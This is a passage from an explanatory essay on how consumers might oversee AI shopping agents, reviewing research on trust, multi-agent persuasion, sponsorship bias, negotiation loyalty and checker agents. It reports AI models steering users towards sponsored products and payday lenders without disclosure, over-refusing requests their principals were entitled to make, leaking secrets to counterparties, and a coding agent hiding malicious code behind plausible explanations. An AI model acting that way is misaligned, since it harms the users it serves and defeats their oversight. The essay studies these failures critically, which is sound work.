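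Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people, nine of whom had flown aircraft. Each supervised four simulated drones on attack missions, with one of four levels of software support. Delays cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and by 36% even with the most automated level of support, in which the drones armed and fired on their own unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Problems that the operator hadn't noticed caused 63% of the waiting under a light workload and 72% under a heavy one.

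One version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work. This seems to have backfired, because people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so this could be chance. But a shopper could similarly spend an evening on a comparison tool's tips for saving $20 on a thermostat and miss the best installation slot.

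The arithmetic doesn't apply neatly to shopping. The drones were identical and independent, whereas the lender's rate may decide which boiler the householder can afford. She also has a week, not half an hour, and can talk to the agents one after another, so fan-out limits only how many she can handle at once. But a seller can make her hurry. If maker A's agent offers $300 off until midnight, she can no longer safely ignore that agent for a day.

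Vendors' agents differ more from robots in what they do while the user looks away. Olsen and Goodrich describe robots as servants that keep working towards the operator's goal until they get stuck. A vendor's agent pursues the vendor's goal, and maker A's agent has no reason to alert the user when maker B cuts its price. Even for cooperative machines, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) finds the older fan-out models too optimistic, because neglect time doesn't separate what the machine can do from how the person behaves.

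People who already run several AI agents report numbers in the same range. Long, Shi and colleagues (*ParallelPilot*, 2026) interviewed 14 developers with long experience of parallel coding agents. Eight usually ran three at a time, and most ran between two and four. One had handed small, isolated problems to 20 agents at once. These developers were experts using agents designed to follow their instructions, so their numbers are probably the upper end of what a shopper could manage.

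Long and colleagues then built a set of tools that included a planner and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. In a test with 16 developers, the tools raised the rate at which they finished tasks by 63% and let them supervise about one more agent at peak. The developers didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A similar dashboard might help the householder follow more offers, but it wouldn't necessarily help her spot a misleading one.

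### When one agent proves unreliable

Keeping track of agents also means remembering which ones to trust. People can judge each machine on its own record, which psychologists call component-specific trust, or they can let one machine's failures affect their opinion of the others, which is system-wide trust.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid for detecting faults, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants tended to treat the two aids as a unit, so an unreliable aid lowered their trust in a reliable one.

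When there are only two gauges and the aid for one is unreliable, half the system is faulty, so some distrust of the other aid seems natural. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) therefore used eight gauges in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right, but distrust spread to those seven as well. It spread further when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed real faults.

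The effect also appears when people only imagine the failure. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 Americans to picture a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake gave lower trust ratings to the autopilot, flaps and landing gear as well as to the masks. A second survey asked 120 people to imagine a hire car with a faulty fuel warning light and got a similar result. The effect sizes were large (partial eta squared of 0.37 and 0.33), but they include the loss of trust in the device that failed.

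Suppose the householder catches maker A's agent lying about noise. If her distrust spreads to the other agents, she may also dismiss a true warning from maker B's agent that boiler A leaks. Competition between the agents helps her only if she believes the one that corrects the lie. System-wide trust would also weaken the penalty for lying, because maker A's competitors would share the loss of trust. An honest agent, such as one from a consumer organisation, would lose the most, since it did nothing to deserve her suspicion.

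It is sensible to let some distrust spread from one agent to another. If two vendors' agents run on the same model, an error by one is a reason to check the other. If all four agents work for companies that want to sell her something, catching one in a lie might be a good reason for her to be careful with the rest. But she would be wrong to treat them as equally unreliable on every subject. Maker B's agent may be biased about boilers, but maker B has no stake in which lender she uses.

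These experiments also don't test whether people can detect a disloyal agent, which is the hardest part of dealing with one. The participants either saw the failures or read about them. When a vendor's agent leaves out the $600 repair, no error message appears, and the householder goes on trusting it. She is more likely to lose trust in an honest agent that makes an obvious mistake than in a dishonest one whose omissions she never notices.

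The closest evidence on how people react to a disloyal agent comes from studies reviewed in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). In one, people who watched an AI behave harmfully in a simulated task with several agents became more distrustful of AI systems in general. Their distrust grew more than distrust of humans did among people who had watched a human misbehave. In another, one algorithm's poor forecasts made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

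### Separate agents or a single voice

Giving the machines clearly separate identities may help. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, asked 82 students to control the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home. Half had one voice assistant for the whole house. The others had four, each with its own name and voice and in charge of one room. Everything worked at first, but then the living-room lights began to fail 40% of the time.

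Among students with four assistants, trust in the living-room assistant fell from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale, and trust in the other three hardly changed. Among students with one assistant, trust in the living-room lights fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to about 65. The number of assistants did not affect how often the students used them.

Lopez and colleagues interpret the single-assistant result as system-wide trust, since students' opinions of the other rooms changed when one room failed. But their opinions improved, the opposite of what happened in the gauge experiments. Perhaps the failures made the other rooms look good by comparison, or perhaps the students had just had more time to see that those rooms worked. If the comparison was the cause, a householder might trust maker B's agent too much, even if it also lies, because maker A's agent lies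 more obviously.

Many of the earlier experiments put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, but the students had no deadline and could set the lights by hand whenever they liked. Lopez and colleagues suggest that this freedom may make it easier for people to judge each machine separately. The householder has some of the same freedom, at least until her house gets cold.

A user who deals with the agents directly gets a separate name and voice for each one without any effort. A personal agent would report everything in one voice, so if it repeated a false claim from maker A, she might blame her own agent, or wrongly remember the claim as something her agent had checked. It could reduce this risk by naming the source of every claim. For example, it could say "Maker A says the boiler is quiet", which is less reassuring than "the boiler is quiet" but more accurate.

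She could also let her personal agent decide whom to believe, but software may have the same weakness. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studied AI agents that could check one another's work. After one component failed, some models began rechecking components that had never failed, and a cluster of failures left far more lasting suspicion than the same number spread out. Only ten runs had failures, all in one kind of game, so this is weak evidence about shopping. Still, a personal agent that caught one vendor lying might waste effort rechecking the honest ones, or give up on them too early.

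### Pressure from several agents

Several agents can also influence a person simply by agreeing with one another. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 93 people, who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Everyone saw the same arguments in the same order, whether one agent presented them all or several agents divided them up.

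When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions towards their own view by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points away from its view. The difference of 0.67 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large given that the three agents said the same things as the one. Three agents were more persuasive than one on video games, but there was no significant difference on cars.

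Five agents did not persuade people significantly more than one did, even though people felt more pressure from them. On a seven-point scale, pressure to agree averaged 3.8 with five agents and 3.1 with one in the discussion of cars, and 3.7 and 2.9 in the discussion of games. Each gap is about 0.7 standard deviations. One participant described the five agents as "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Song and colleagues suggest that people felt five opposing agents threatened their freedom to decide, so some held more firmly to their own views.

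The host agent that ran the discussion may have increased the pressure. Some participants said it had pointed out that all the other agents agreed, which made them feel like the odd one out. Age may also have contributed, since people in the five-agent group were about seven years younger on average than the other participants, and younger people within that group tended to feel more pressure.

People reported about the same informational influence (accepting a view because others seem to know something) from five agreeing agents as from one. This was sensible, because agents that share a model may repeat one opinion several times without adding any evidence. But it means that the extra agents' influence came mainly from people's wish to fit in, which is a poor basis for decisions such as which boiler to buy.

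Song and colleagues studied only agents that agreed, and left dissent to future research. Rival vendors' agents would disagree about a lot. Studies of human groups have found that consensus strengthens social pressure, so disagreement between makers A and B should make it easier for the householder to reject both. She would also talk to them in separate windows, with no host to tell her she was outnumbered. However, Song and colleagues mention earlier work on multi-agent interfaces in which people felt overwhelmed or confused when agents told them different things.

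But the rivals would not disagree about replacing the old boiler, so she might hear four agents in a row treat the replacement as settled. This would be close to the unanimous group in the experiment, on the question where the agents' shared interest differs from hers. Knowing who pays them might help her resist, but Song and colleagues' participants had no reason to suspect a sales motive, so their results don't show how much it would help.

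A single vendor could also create a false consensus. The boiler marketplace might introduce her to a heating expert, a finance expert and a customer adviser, all running on the same model and instructions. Song and colleagues themselves warn that malicious actors could use groups of agents to manipulate opinion. She would need to know how many companies were behind the agents before treating their opinions as independent.

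### Overseeing a single agent

With a personal agent, the householder has one conversation to follow instead of four, which anyone can keep track of. A group of agents can't pressure her if she never speaks to them. But to check the agent's shortlist completely, she would have to go back to the makers, the marketplace and the lender, which would save her no work. The agent is useful only if she checks some of its work rather than all of it, so she needs to choose carefully what to check.

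Programmers are not very good at this, even in their own field. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. In two more tasks the code visibly failed the checks, and in the other two it was correct.

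Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that they would have caught the missed defects by looking for five more minutes.

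People did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain the misses. In 40 cases they examined something related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 cases and solved it in 26, and they fixed two other defects in other ways. Many of the remaining checks were too general to find anything, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work.

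In one task, the faulty code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. If the householder asked her personal agent whether it was sure that boiler A was best, that would be like rerunning the example. She would learn more by getting maker B's price herself and comparing it with the price her agent reported, or by asking why the shortlist didn't include a repair.

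To think of such a test, she has to know roughly what could go wrong. People who rated themselves advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects, and beginners caught 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So someone who uses a personal agent every day may be no better than a new user at checking its choice of boiler.

Feedback may help. After participants saw their results halfway through, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but they chose better what to check. Practice could explain some of the improvement. A householder gets little practice or feedback when buying a boiler, because she rarely buys one and nobody tells her afterwards which offers her agent passed over.

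A visible failure also seems to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. If it holds up, a personal agent that is nearly always right would give its user little reason to stay alert.

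The coding agent in this experiment had no reason to hide its mistakes, but a disloyal one might explain them away. Long and colleagues cite a study in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted malicious code, and 94% of them failed to detect it. Even when a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the code. Most of the failures came from minimal review, but in 22% the agent had a plausible cover story. This is some of the most relevant evidence on agents with opposed interests, and the results are much worse than those for agents that simply make mistakes. The developers presumably thought the agent was on their side, as the householder would with a personal agent, whereas she would at least know to be suspicious of a vendor's agent.

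More information won't necessarily help the householder. Long and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a single task generates about 12 actions and 3,200 words. At 238 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed for an adult, that would take more than 13 minutes to read. Senator Warner's draft bill would entitle her to see her agent's log, but a log of negotiations with four vendors could easily take longer to read than it would have taken her to negotiate with them herself.

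Asking for her approval at each step has a similar problem. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people faced with a stream of requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also argue that people who hand over a task lose, over time, the skills they need to judge it. Someone who lets an agent do all her shopping may gradually forget what things cost. The paper is a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, and its argument applies to users with only one agent.

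Experienced users look for ways to avoid constant checking. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. It identifies four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it as it runs, and reviewing the result. Developers had trouble reviewing code they hadn't written, and some took shortcuts such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct, which can miss silent defects like those Dissanayake and colleagues describe.

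Setting limits and planning depend least on sustained attention, so they suit a shopper best. The householder could tell her agent to spend no more than $7,000, never to sign a loan without her, and to get a price for repairing the old boiler whenever it recommends a new one. She could write these instructions once, when she isn't tired. The first two would work even if she stopped watching, as long as the payment system and the lender enforced them. Neither would stop the agent from choosing the worse of two boilers under $7,000.

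## Whether a single agent stays loyal to its user

A personal agent can keep to every limit its user sets and still fail her. It may favour someone else who pays or instructs it, for instance by recommending maker A's boiler because maker A pays the agent's provider a commission. Even without a hidden sponsor, it may give way to the other side, for instance by telling maker A's agent that she can spend up to $7,000. Banning commissions would remove one reason for favouritism, but it wouldn't stop the agent from revealing her budget.

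### When the provider has a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as booking assistants for a flight website. In standing instructions, they encouraged each model to favour certain airlines that paid the site a commission, but they let the model decide. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or another that cost little more than half as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They chose the sponsors at random so that a model's bias for or against an airline wouldn't distort the result.

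Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models have replaced these and may behave differently, but the wide range suggests that a user's protection depends heavily on which model her provider chose.

On average, the models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well-off (64% of the time) than to those who seemed poorer (49%). Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Just Ask for a Table* and found a much larger effect when they told GPT-3.5 the user's exact wealth. With a 1% commission, it recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users who had $500 and 93% of those who had $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. A richer traveller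 may well mind the extra cost less. But the case for a personal agent depends on users telling it everything, and here the model was more likely to recommend the sponsored flight when it was told the user was rich.

In another test, the user named the airline she wanted, which wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the settings. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when models brought up a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever disclosed it, although it was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive sponsored flight in the main test.

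The most worrying test involved payday lenders, which make short-term, high-cost loans. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had standing instructions to promote these lenders when "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models shown recommended them at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

The travel blog View from the Wing argues, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the models were just following instructions, and that this isn't evidence that real assistants steer their users. It also objects that the study treats the cheapest flight as the best one, and Wu and colleagues accept that travellers care about more than price. The blog is right that the experiment doesn't show what companies tell their assistants to do. But the householder can't read her agent's instructions,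 so she needs to know what it would do if they favoured a sponsor. Following instructions also explains the payday-loan result less well, because the instructions allowed promotion only when it would help the user.

Telling an agent whom it works for may be enough to bias it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wadi and Ma varied whom a shopping agent acted for. Their paper found, according to its title as listed in *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), that role assignment "induces sponsorship bias in LLM recommenders". If this is right, a retailer's agent could favour sponsors without being told to.

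People respond to this kind of steering. In two experiments with 2,012 participants, Salvi and colleagues randomly chose some e-books as sponsored and compared an AI that actively promoted them in conversation with ordinary search placement. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, persuasion substantially increased the share of people who picked a sponsored book. But there was no clear evidence that the persuaded group valued their books less, since they were not significantly less willing to keep them rather than take $1.

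### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also looked for a way for ordinary users to counter sponsored recommendations. They tested ten open-weight models, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. Without a countermeasure, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the two OpenAI models 53.0% of the time.

When the user's message included a short request to put every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0%.

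| Request added to the user's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0% |

The table was probably only part of the reason for the improvement, because asking for the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well without one. Asking the assistant to be independent worked much less well. The householder may therefore do better to give her agent a clear criterion than to ask it to be loyal.

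Boilers are harder to compare on a single criterion than flights. The cheapest may be noisy or costly to run, so the householder would have to say how much a longer warranty or lower gas bills are worth to her. A table also contains only the options the agent includes. In the experiment, the model was given both flights, whereas the householder's agent might never look into the $600 repair. She could ask for a row showing the cost of repairing the old boiler.

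Maier and colleagues didn't test the table on payday loans, which the open models promoted in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. These figures count any mention of the lenders, including warnings against them. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low. They argue that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, which leaves the model's own training as the main protection. This may be too pessimistic, since a table showing the full cost of each loan might deter some people from borrowing.

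### Advertising in assistants and in their tools

By late August 2026, ads in ChatGPT were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which says the ads help fund the free version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and it was available in 89 countries.

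OpenAI's stated policy rules out the arrangement that Wu and colleagues tested. In *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), which announced a new format for image ads, OpenAI said that it would label ads clearly and that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. But the conversation does influence which ads appear, because a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages before an auction selects the ads, as Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

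Other providers have made different choices. Meta says Muse carries no advertising. Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. It extended these ads to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to Maier and colleagues.

It is easier for outsiders to check where an ad appears than whether it affected the answer. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT keeps its ads separate, below the reply. The paper itself studies ads that reach an agent through the tools it uses. Even a provider without sponsors might not notice these ads.

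Agents often use outside tools, such as a price-search service, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A tool's operator can put ads in the results it sends to the agent. The user may never see those results, so the agent's model determines whether the ads reach the user and whether they are identified as ads.

Such advertising is still rare. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of it at 579 of 101,363 openly accessible addresses for these tools, or 0.57%. They call this a lower bound, partly because they couldn't test tools that require a login. Disclosure was poor. Only 9.3% of 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for. About 65% of the links hid where they led. The ads often changed when a query showed that the user wanted to buy something, but each tool's disclosures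 stayed the same.

Missing ad labels matter because agents use labels to judge products. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), AI shopping agents penalise products labelled "Sponsored" but favour products the platform endorses. An agent might therefore discount an honestly labelled ad for boiler A but be misled by an unlabelled ad for boiler B or by a marketplace's "top pick" badge.

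Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard label for every ad in a tool's results. The label would name the advertiser, the reason the ad was selected and the link's destination, and the user's app could display it regardless of what the model wrote. On about half of the servers that return ads, the operators insert the ads themselves, so a rule that applied only to advertising networks would miss many ads. An operator could still omit the label, but the app could check the links for commission codes.

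### Giving way to the other side

Even an agent without a sponsor has to protect its user's interests when it deals with someone who wants something from it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a test of this with 75 situations. In each one, an agent receives a private briefing from its principal and then talks to a counterparty who probes for information or pushes for concessions. The paper distinguishes six ways an agent can fail, shown here with examples from the boiler purchase.

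| Type of failure | What the agent does | Boiler example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveals a private fact | Tells maker A that the householder can spend $7,000 |
| Capitulation | Abandons her position under pressure | Drops a demand for free installation because maker A threatens to end the talks |
| Posture | Hints that she is in a weak position | Mentions that she seems desperate for heat |
| Authoring | Puts a secret or a concession in writing | Includes her ceiling in an email asking for quotes |
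| Moderation | Breaks a third party's confidence | Reveals what a neighbour privately said he paid |
| Sanity | Refuses a reasonable request from her | Won't summarise her own budget for her |

One short exchange can contain several of these failures. In Li and Shi's example, a woman advertises her car for $15,000 and asks her agent not to reveal that her minimum is $12,000 or that she is keen to sell. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent reveals it. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500 in cash. The agent accepts, even though this is below her minimum, and adds that she seems quite motivated, which weakens her position for the rest of the negotiation.

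Li and Shi blame the way developers train models to help the person they are talking to. That person is normally the user, but here it is the buyer, so an agent that tries to be helpful and agreeable works against the user it represents.

The study tested 13 models on a core set of 36 situations, each with three versions of the standing instructions, and repeated the whole test five times. Nine models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, failed in 5.5% to 19.5% of trials. The other four failed more often: GLM-4.6 in 46%, GPT-5 mini in 53.6%, GPT-5 in 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%.

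These three models leaked secrets in only 3% of trials but over-refused in 67%, turning down requests that their principal was entitled to make or had authorised. If the householder's agent behaved like this, it might keep her ceiling secret but refuse to disclose her income to the lender, even though she had told it to. The nine better models leaked in 12% of trials and over-refused in 14%.

Li and Shi drew the core set from a larger group that they had deliberately weighted towards over-refusal, which could have exaggerated the gap. But the gap remained on 24 new situations that covered the six types of failure more evenly. The better models they could test leaked in 18% of trials on these situations, so even an agent built on one of them might give away something private in nearly one in five difficult negotiations.

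The exact figures warrant caution. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for its users, so the company gains if people take this problem seriously. Language models played the counterparties and judged the results. The main judge, GPT-5 mini, was one of the models under test, though its poor score suggests that it didn't favour itself. Three judges agreed perfectly on a sample of 60 conversations, but Li and Shi had picked conversations with a clear verdict. On borderline replies from a small model that Li and Shi had trained, two judges agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

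Li and Shi also warn that human counterparties could use tactics that their scripted ones didn't. This matters less for the householder, whose agent would mostly face other AI agents. But a boiler maker could tune its agent over thousands of sales to find out what buyers will pay.

### Why leaks and refusals trade off

Li and Shi tried to reduce both leaks and over-refusals, but found that reducing one usually increased the other. They trained small models to imitate a larger one that followed their loyalty rules. They then repeated the training, used about four times as much data, and tried rewarding good behaviour directly. None of these changes produced a model clearly better on both counts than their best early version.

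They see a similar trade-off in Anthropic's account of two versions of its Claude Opus model. Anthropic trained version 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Version 4.8, which did not get this training, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. This trade-off occurred in a commercial product and involved honesty rather than over-refusal.

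Li and Shi conclude that the limit is structural, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. Their training experiments used only small models. Overall failure rates, which count both leaks and refusals, also varied more than threefold among the nine better models, so some models seem to manage the trade-off much better than others.

If the householder has to choose, she should probably prefer an agent that refuses slightly too often. She can see a refusal and correct it, perhaps by confirming that the lender may know her income. She may never find out that her agent leaked her ceiling, and she can't make maker A forget it.

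### Loyalty instructions and paid agents

The simplest remedy is to include rules for loyalty in an agent's standing instructions. Li and Shi drew up seven such rules after studying more than 50 failed conversations. They require the agent to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose credentials and deadlines may be tactics, and to refuse without describing what it is withholding. The agent should never make an offer that reaches the principal's private limit, and should hold any permission to concede more in reserve.

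These rules helped some models. In a single run, Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 25% to 12%. But the nine better models as a group showed no significant improvement, and the three that over-refused got worse. GPT-5 mini's failure rate rose from 44% to 76%. The rules could also make an agent mistake its own principal for a suspicious stranger. In a separate test of 12 such cases, the agent wrongly refused its principal nine times. Li and Shi cut the wrong refusals to three by labelling each message to show whether the agent was talking to its principal or to someone else.

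Loyalty instructions are no more dependable against sponsors. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, most recommended fewer sponsored flights, though many still recommended some. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recommended more, often choosing the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. When Maier and colleagues gave GPT-4o a similar instruction, its rate fell from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table reduced it to zero. The provider writes the standing instructions, so a user can't count on them if the provider has a sponsor.

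She could pay for an agent instead, so that its provider has less need of sponsors. Muse's cheaper subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. If a free agent steered her to a boiler that cost $800 more than she needed to pay, the extra money would have paid for more than three years of the subscription. But a provider can charge her and still collect commissions. Its agent may also pick up ads from outside tools, and a subscription doesn't make the agent better at keeping secrets from maker A.

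People who can't afford a subscription would still face sponsored advice. Wu and colleagues warn that this weakens the argument that advertising makes AI more accessible, because the free version may serve its users less well. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) would hold free and paid agents to the same standard. Providers would have to disclose a conflict of interest, remove it or decline to advise. For example, an assistant whose owner took money from payday lenders would have to say so when someone asked about business loans. Erickson admits that loyal behaviour can reduce engagement and so conflict with a technology company's short-term interests. This is one reason Genasci Smith and colleagues want a legal duty of loyalty.

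### Outside certification

An independent body could test agents and publish the results, as consumer magazines do for washing machines. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) proposes public dashboards for comparing shopping agents across models and releases. It found that agents generally respond to price, ratings and reviews in the expected directions, but how strongly they respond varies widely between models. Someone on a tight budget could use these comparisons to avoid an agent that gives little weight to price.

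A certifier's choice of how to score agents can change the result. Maier and colleagues had three language models judge the same 1,000 replies, and the share counted as recommending the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. If agents failed when that share exceeded 60%, the same replies would pass with one judge and fail with the other two. An early version of the test produced a rate of 4.7% because the judge used up its allotted space on reasoning before giving a verdict. Certifiers would therefore need to publish their code and check a sample of verdicts by hand.

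Certificates can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured sponsors much less often than Wu and colleagues' results implied. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model without renaming it. A provider can change an agent's standing instructions even more easily. The certifier would therefore have to test the finished product rather than the model alone, and repeat the test without warning.

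### A second agent as a check

The householder could have another agent review her personal agent's work. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes such a system for automatic purchases. The shopping agent has a standing instruction to complete the purchase and not to bother the user unless necessary. A second, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, not the standing instruction, so the pressure to finish the purchase can't influence it directly. If it finds that the information doesn't justify buying, the system lets the shopping agent do no more than ask the user to confirm.

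Withholding the standing instruction from the checker would also help against a sponsor. If a provider told the householder's agent to favour boiler A, a checker without that instruction could compare the choice with her needs. The checker can be cautious, because a mistaken objection only means she has to answer an unnecessary question. But if it objected to every purchase, she might start approving them without reading.

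A check of this kind is much less useful if the checker shares the first agent's faults. Suppose the first agent makes a bad recommendation in 30 out of 100 purchases. A checker that misses one bad recommendation in five would let 6 through. A checker that runs on the same model and makes similar mistakes might miss four in five and let 24 through. The householder would still see it as a second opinion, and might trust the recommendation more than she would have without a check.

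Using a different model reduces this danger, although models from different companies also make some of the same errors. A different model doesn't help if both agents receive the same bad information. If the first agent sends over a shortlist of two boilers, the checker can compare them but can't detect that the repair is missing. If both use a price-search tool that adds unlabelled ads, both may recommend the advertised boiler. A provider that runs both agents could also instruct both to favour its sponsor.

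The first agent shouldn't choose its own checker either. *The Quiet Bundling* reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each tended to pick their own model as the judge when designing systems for evaluating AI.

The householder would get a more independent check by describing her problem from the beginning to another provider's agent, including the failing boiler, the deadline, the budget and the size of the house. She should ask for its recommendation before showing it the first agent's choice. If it suggested a repair, she could ask the first agent why it hadn't, and get a heating engineer to look at the boiler.

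This would help her catch a bad recommendation but would come too late to stop a leak. To prevent a leak, a checker would have to read every message before her agent sent it. Ordinary software could do part of this by blocking any message that contained "$7,000" or "seven thousand", much as PrincipalBench searches conversations for different wordings of each secret. Such software wouldn't catch a remark that she was in a hurry. A language model might, but she would first have to tell it what to keep secret, which means trusting a second agent with the same information.

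## What happens when agents bargain with agents

A personal agent could keep all the householder's secrets, favour no sponsor, and still get her a worse deal than she could have got herself. Researchers could test whether this happens by taking shoppers with the same needs and having half bargain directly with vendors' agents while the other half send personal agents. They don't appear to have done this yet. The nearest experiment compares people who could let an AI make their moves with people who had no AI, but the participants traded with other people rather than with vendors' agents.

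### Acting alone or sending a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours, and each colour was worth a different amount to each player. Nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or refused. After nine turns, the players kept whatever value they had gained.

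Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of optional help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser recommended moves, which the player could change. A coach commented on moves the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

In an earlier study with the same rules, groups without AI captured 53.7% of the gains that perfect trading would have produced. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, while the adviser and the coach made no significant difference. The delegate's effect is uncertain, because its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 when Zhu, Thain and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. Yet 44% of the players said they would choose the adviser if they played again, and only 19% chose the delegate.

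The adviser's proposals were about as good as the delegate's, but people often changed or ignored them and went back to cautious swaps that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip. Time pressure may explain part of this, because players had 60 seconds for each turn and the model used more than 10 of them.

This is weak evidence that the householder should send a delegate. Players in the game gained mostly by finding swaps that helped both sides, whereas every dollar she saves on a boiler is a dollar the maker loses. The delegates' good proposals also benefited players who weren't using them, so the group's gains don't show that a delegate gets a better deal for its own user.

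People may also bargain differently with software than with each other. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), some studies find close similarities between negotiations among people, among AI agents and between the two, while others find important differences. A person can do well against a seller's agent. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* journalists talked one into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. But a boiler maker that lost stock this way would soon set a minimum price in its ordinary software, where buyers couldn't negotiate it down.

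### Anthropic's marketplace

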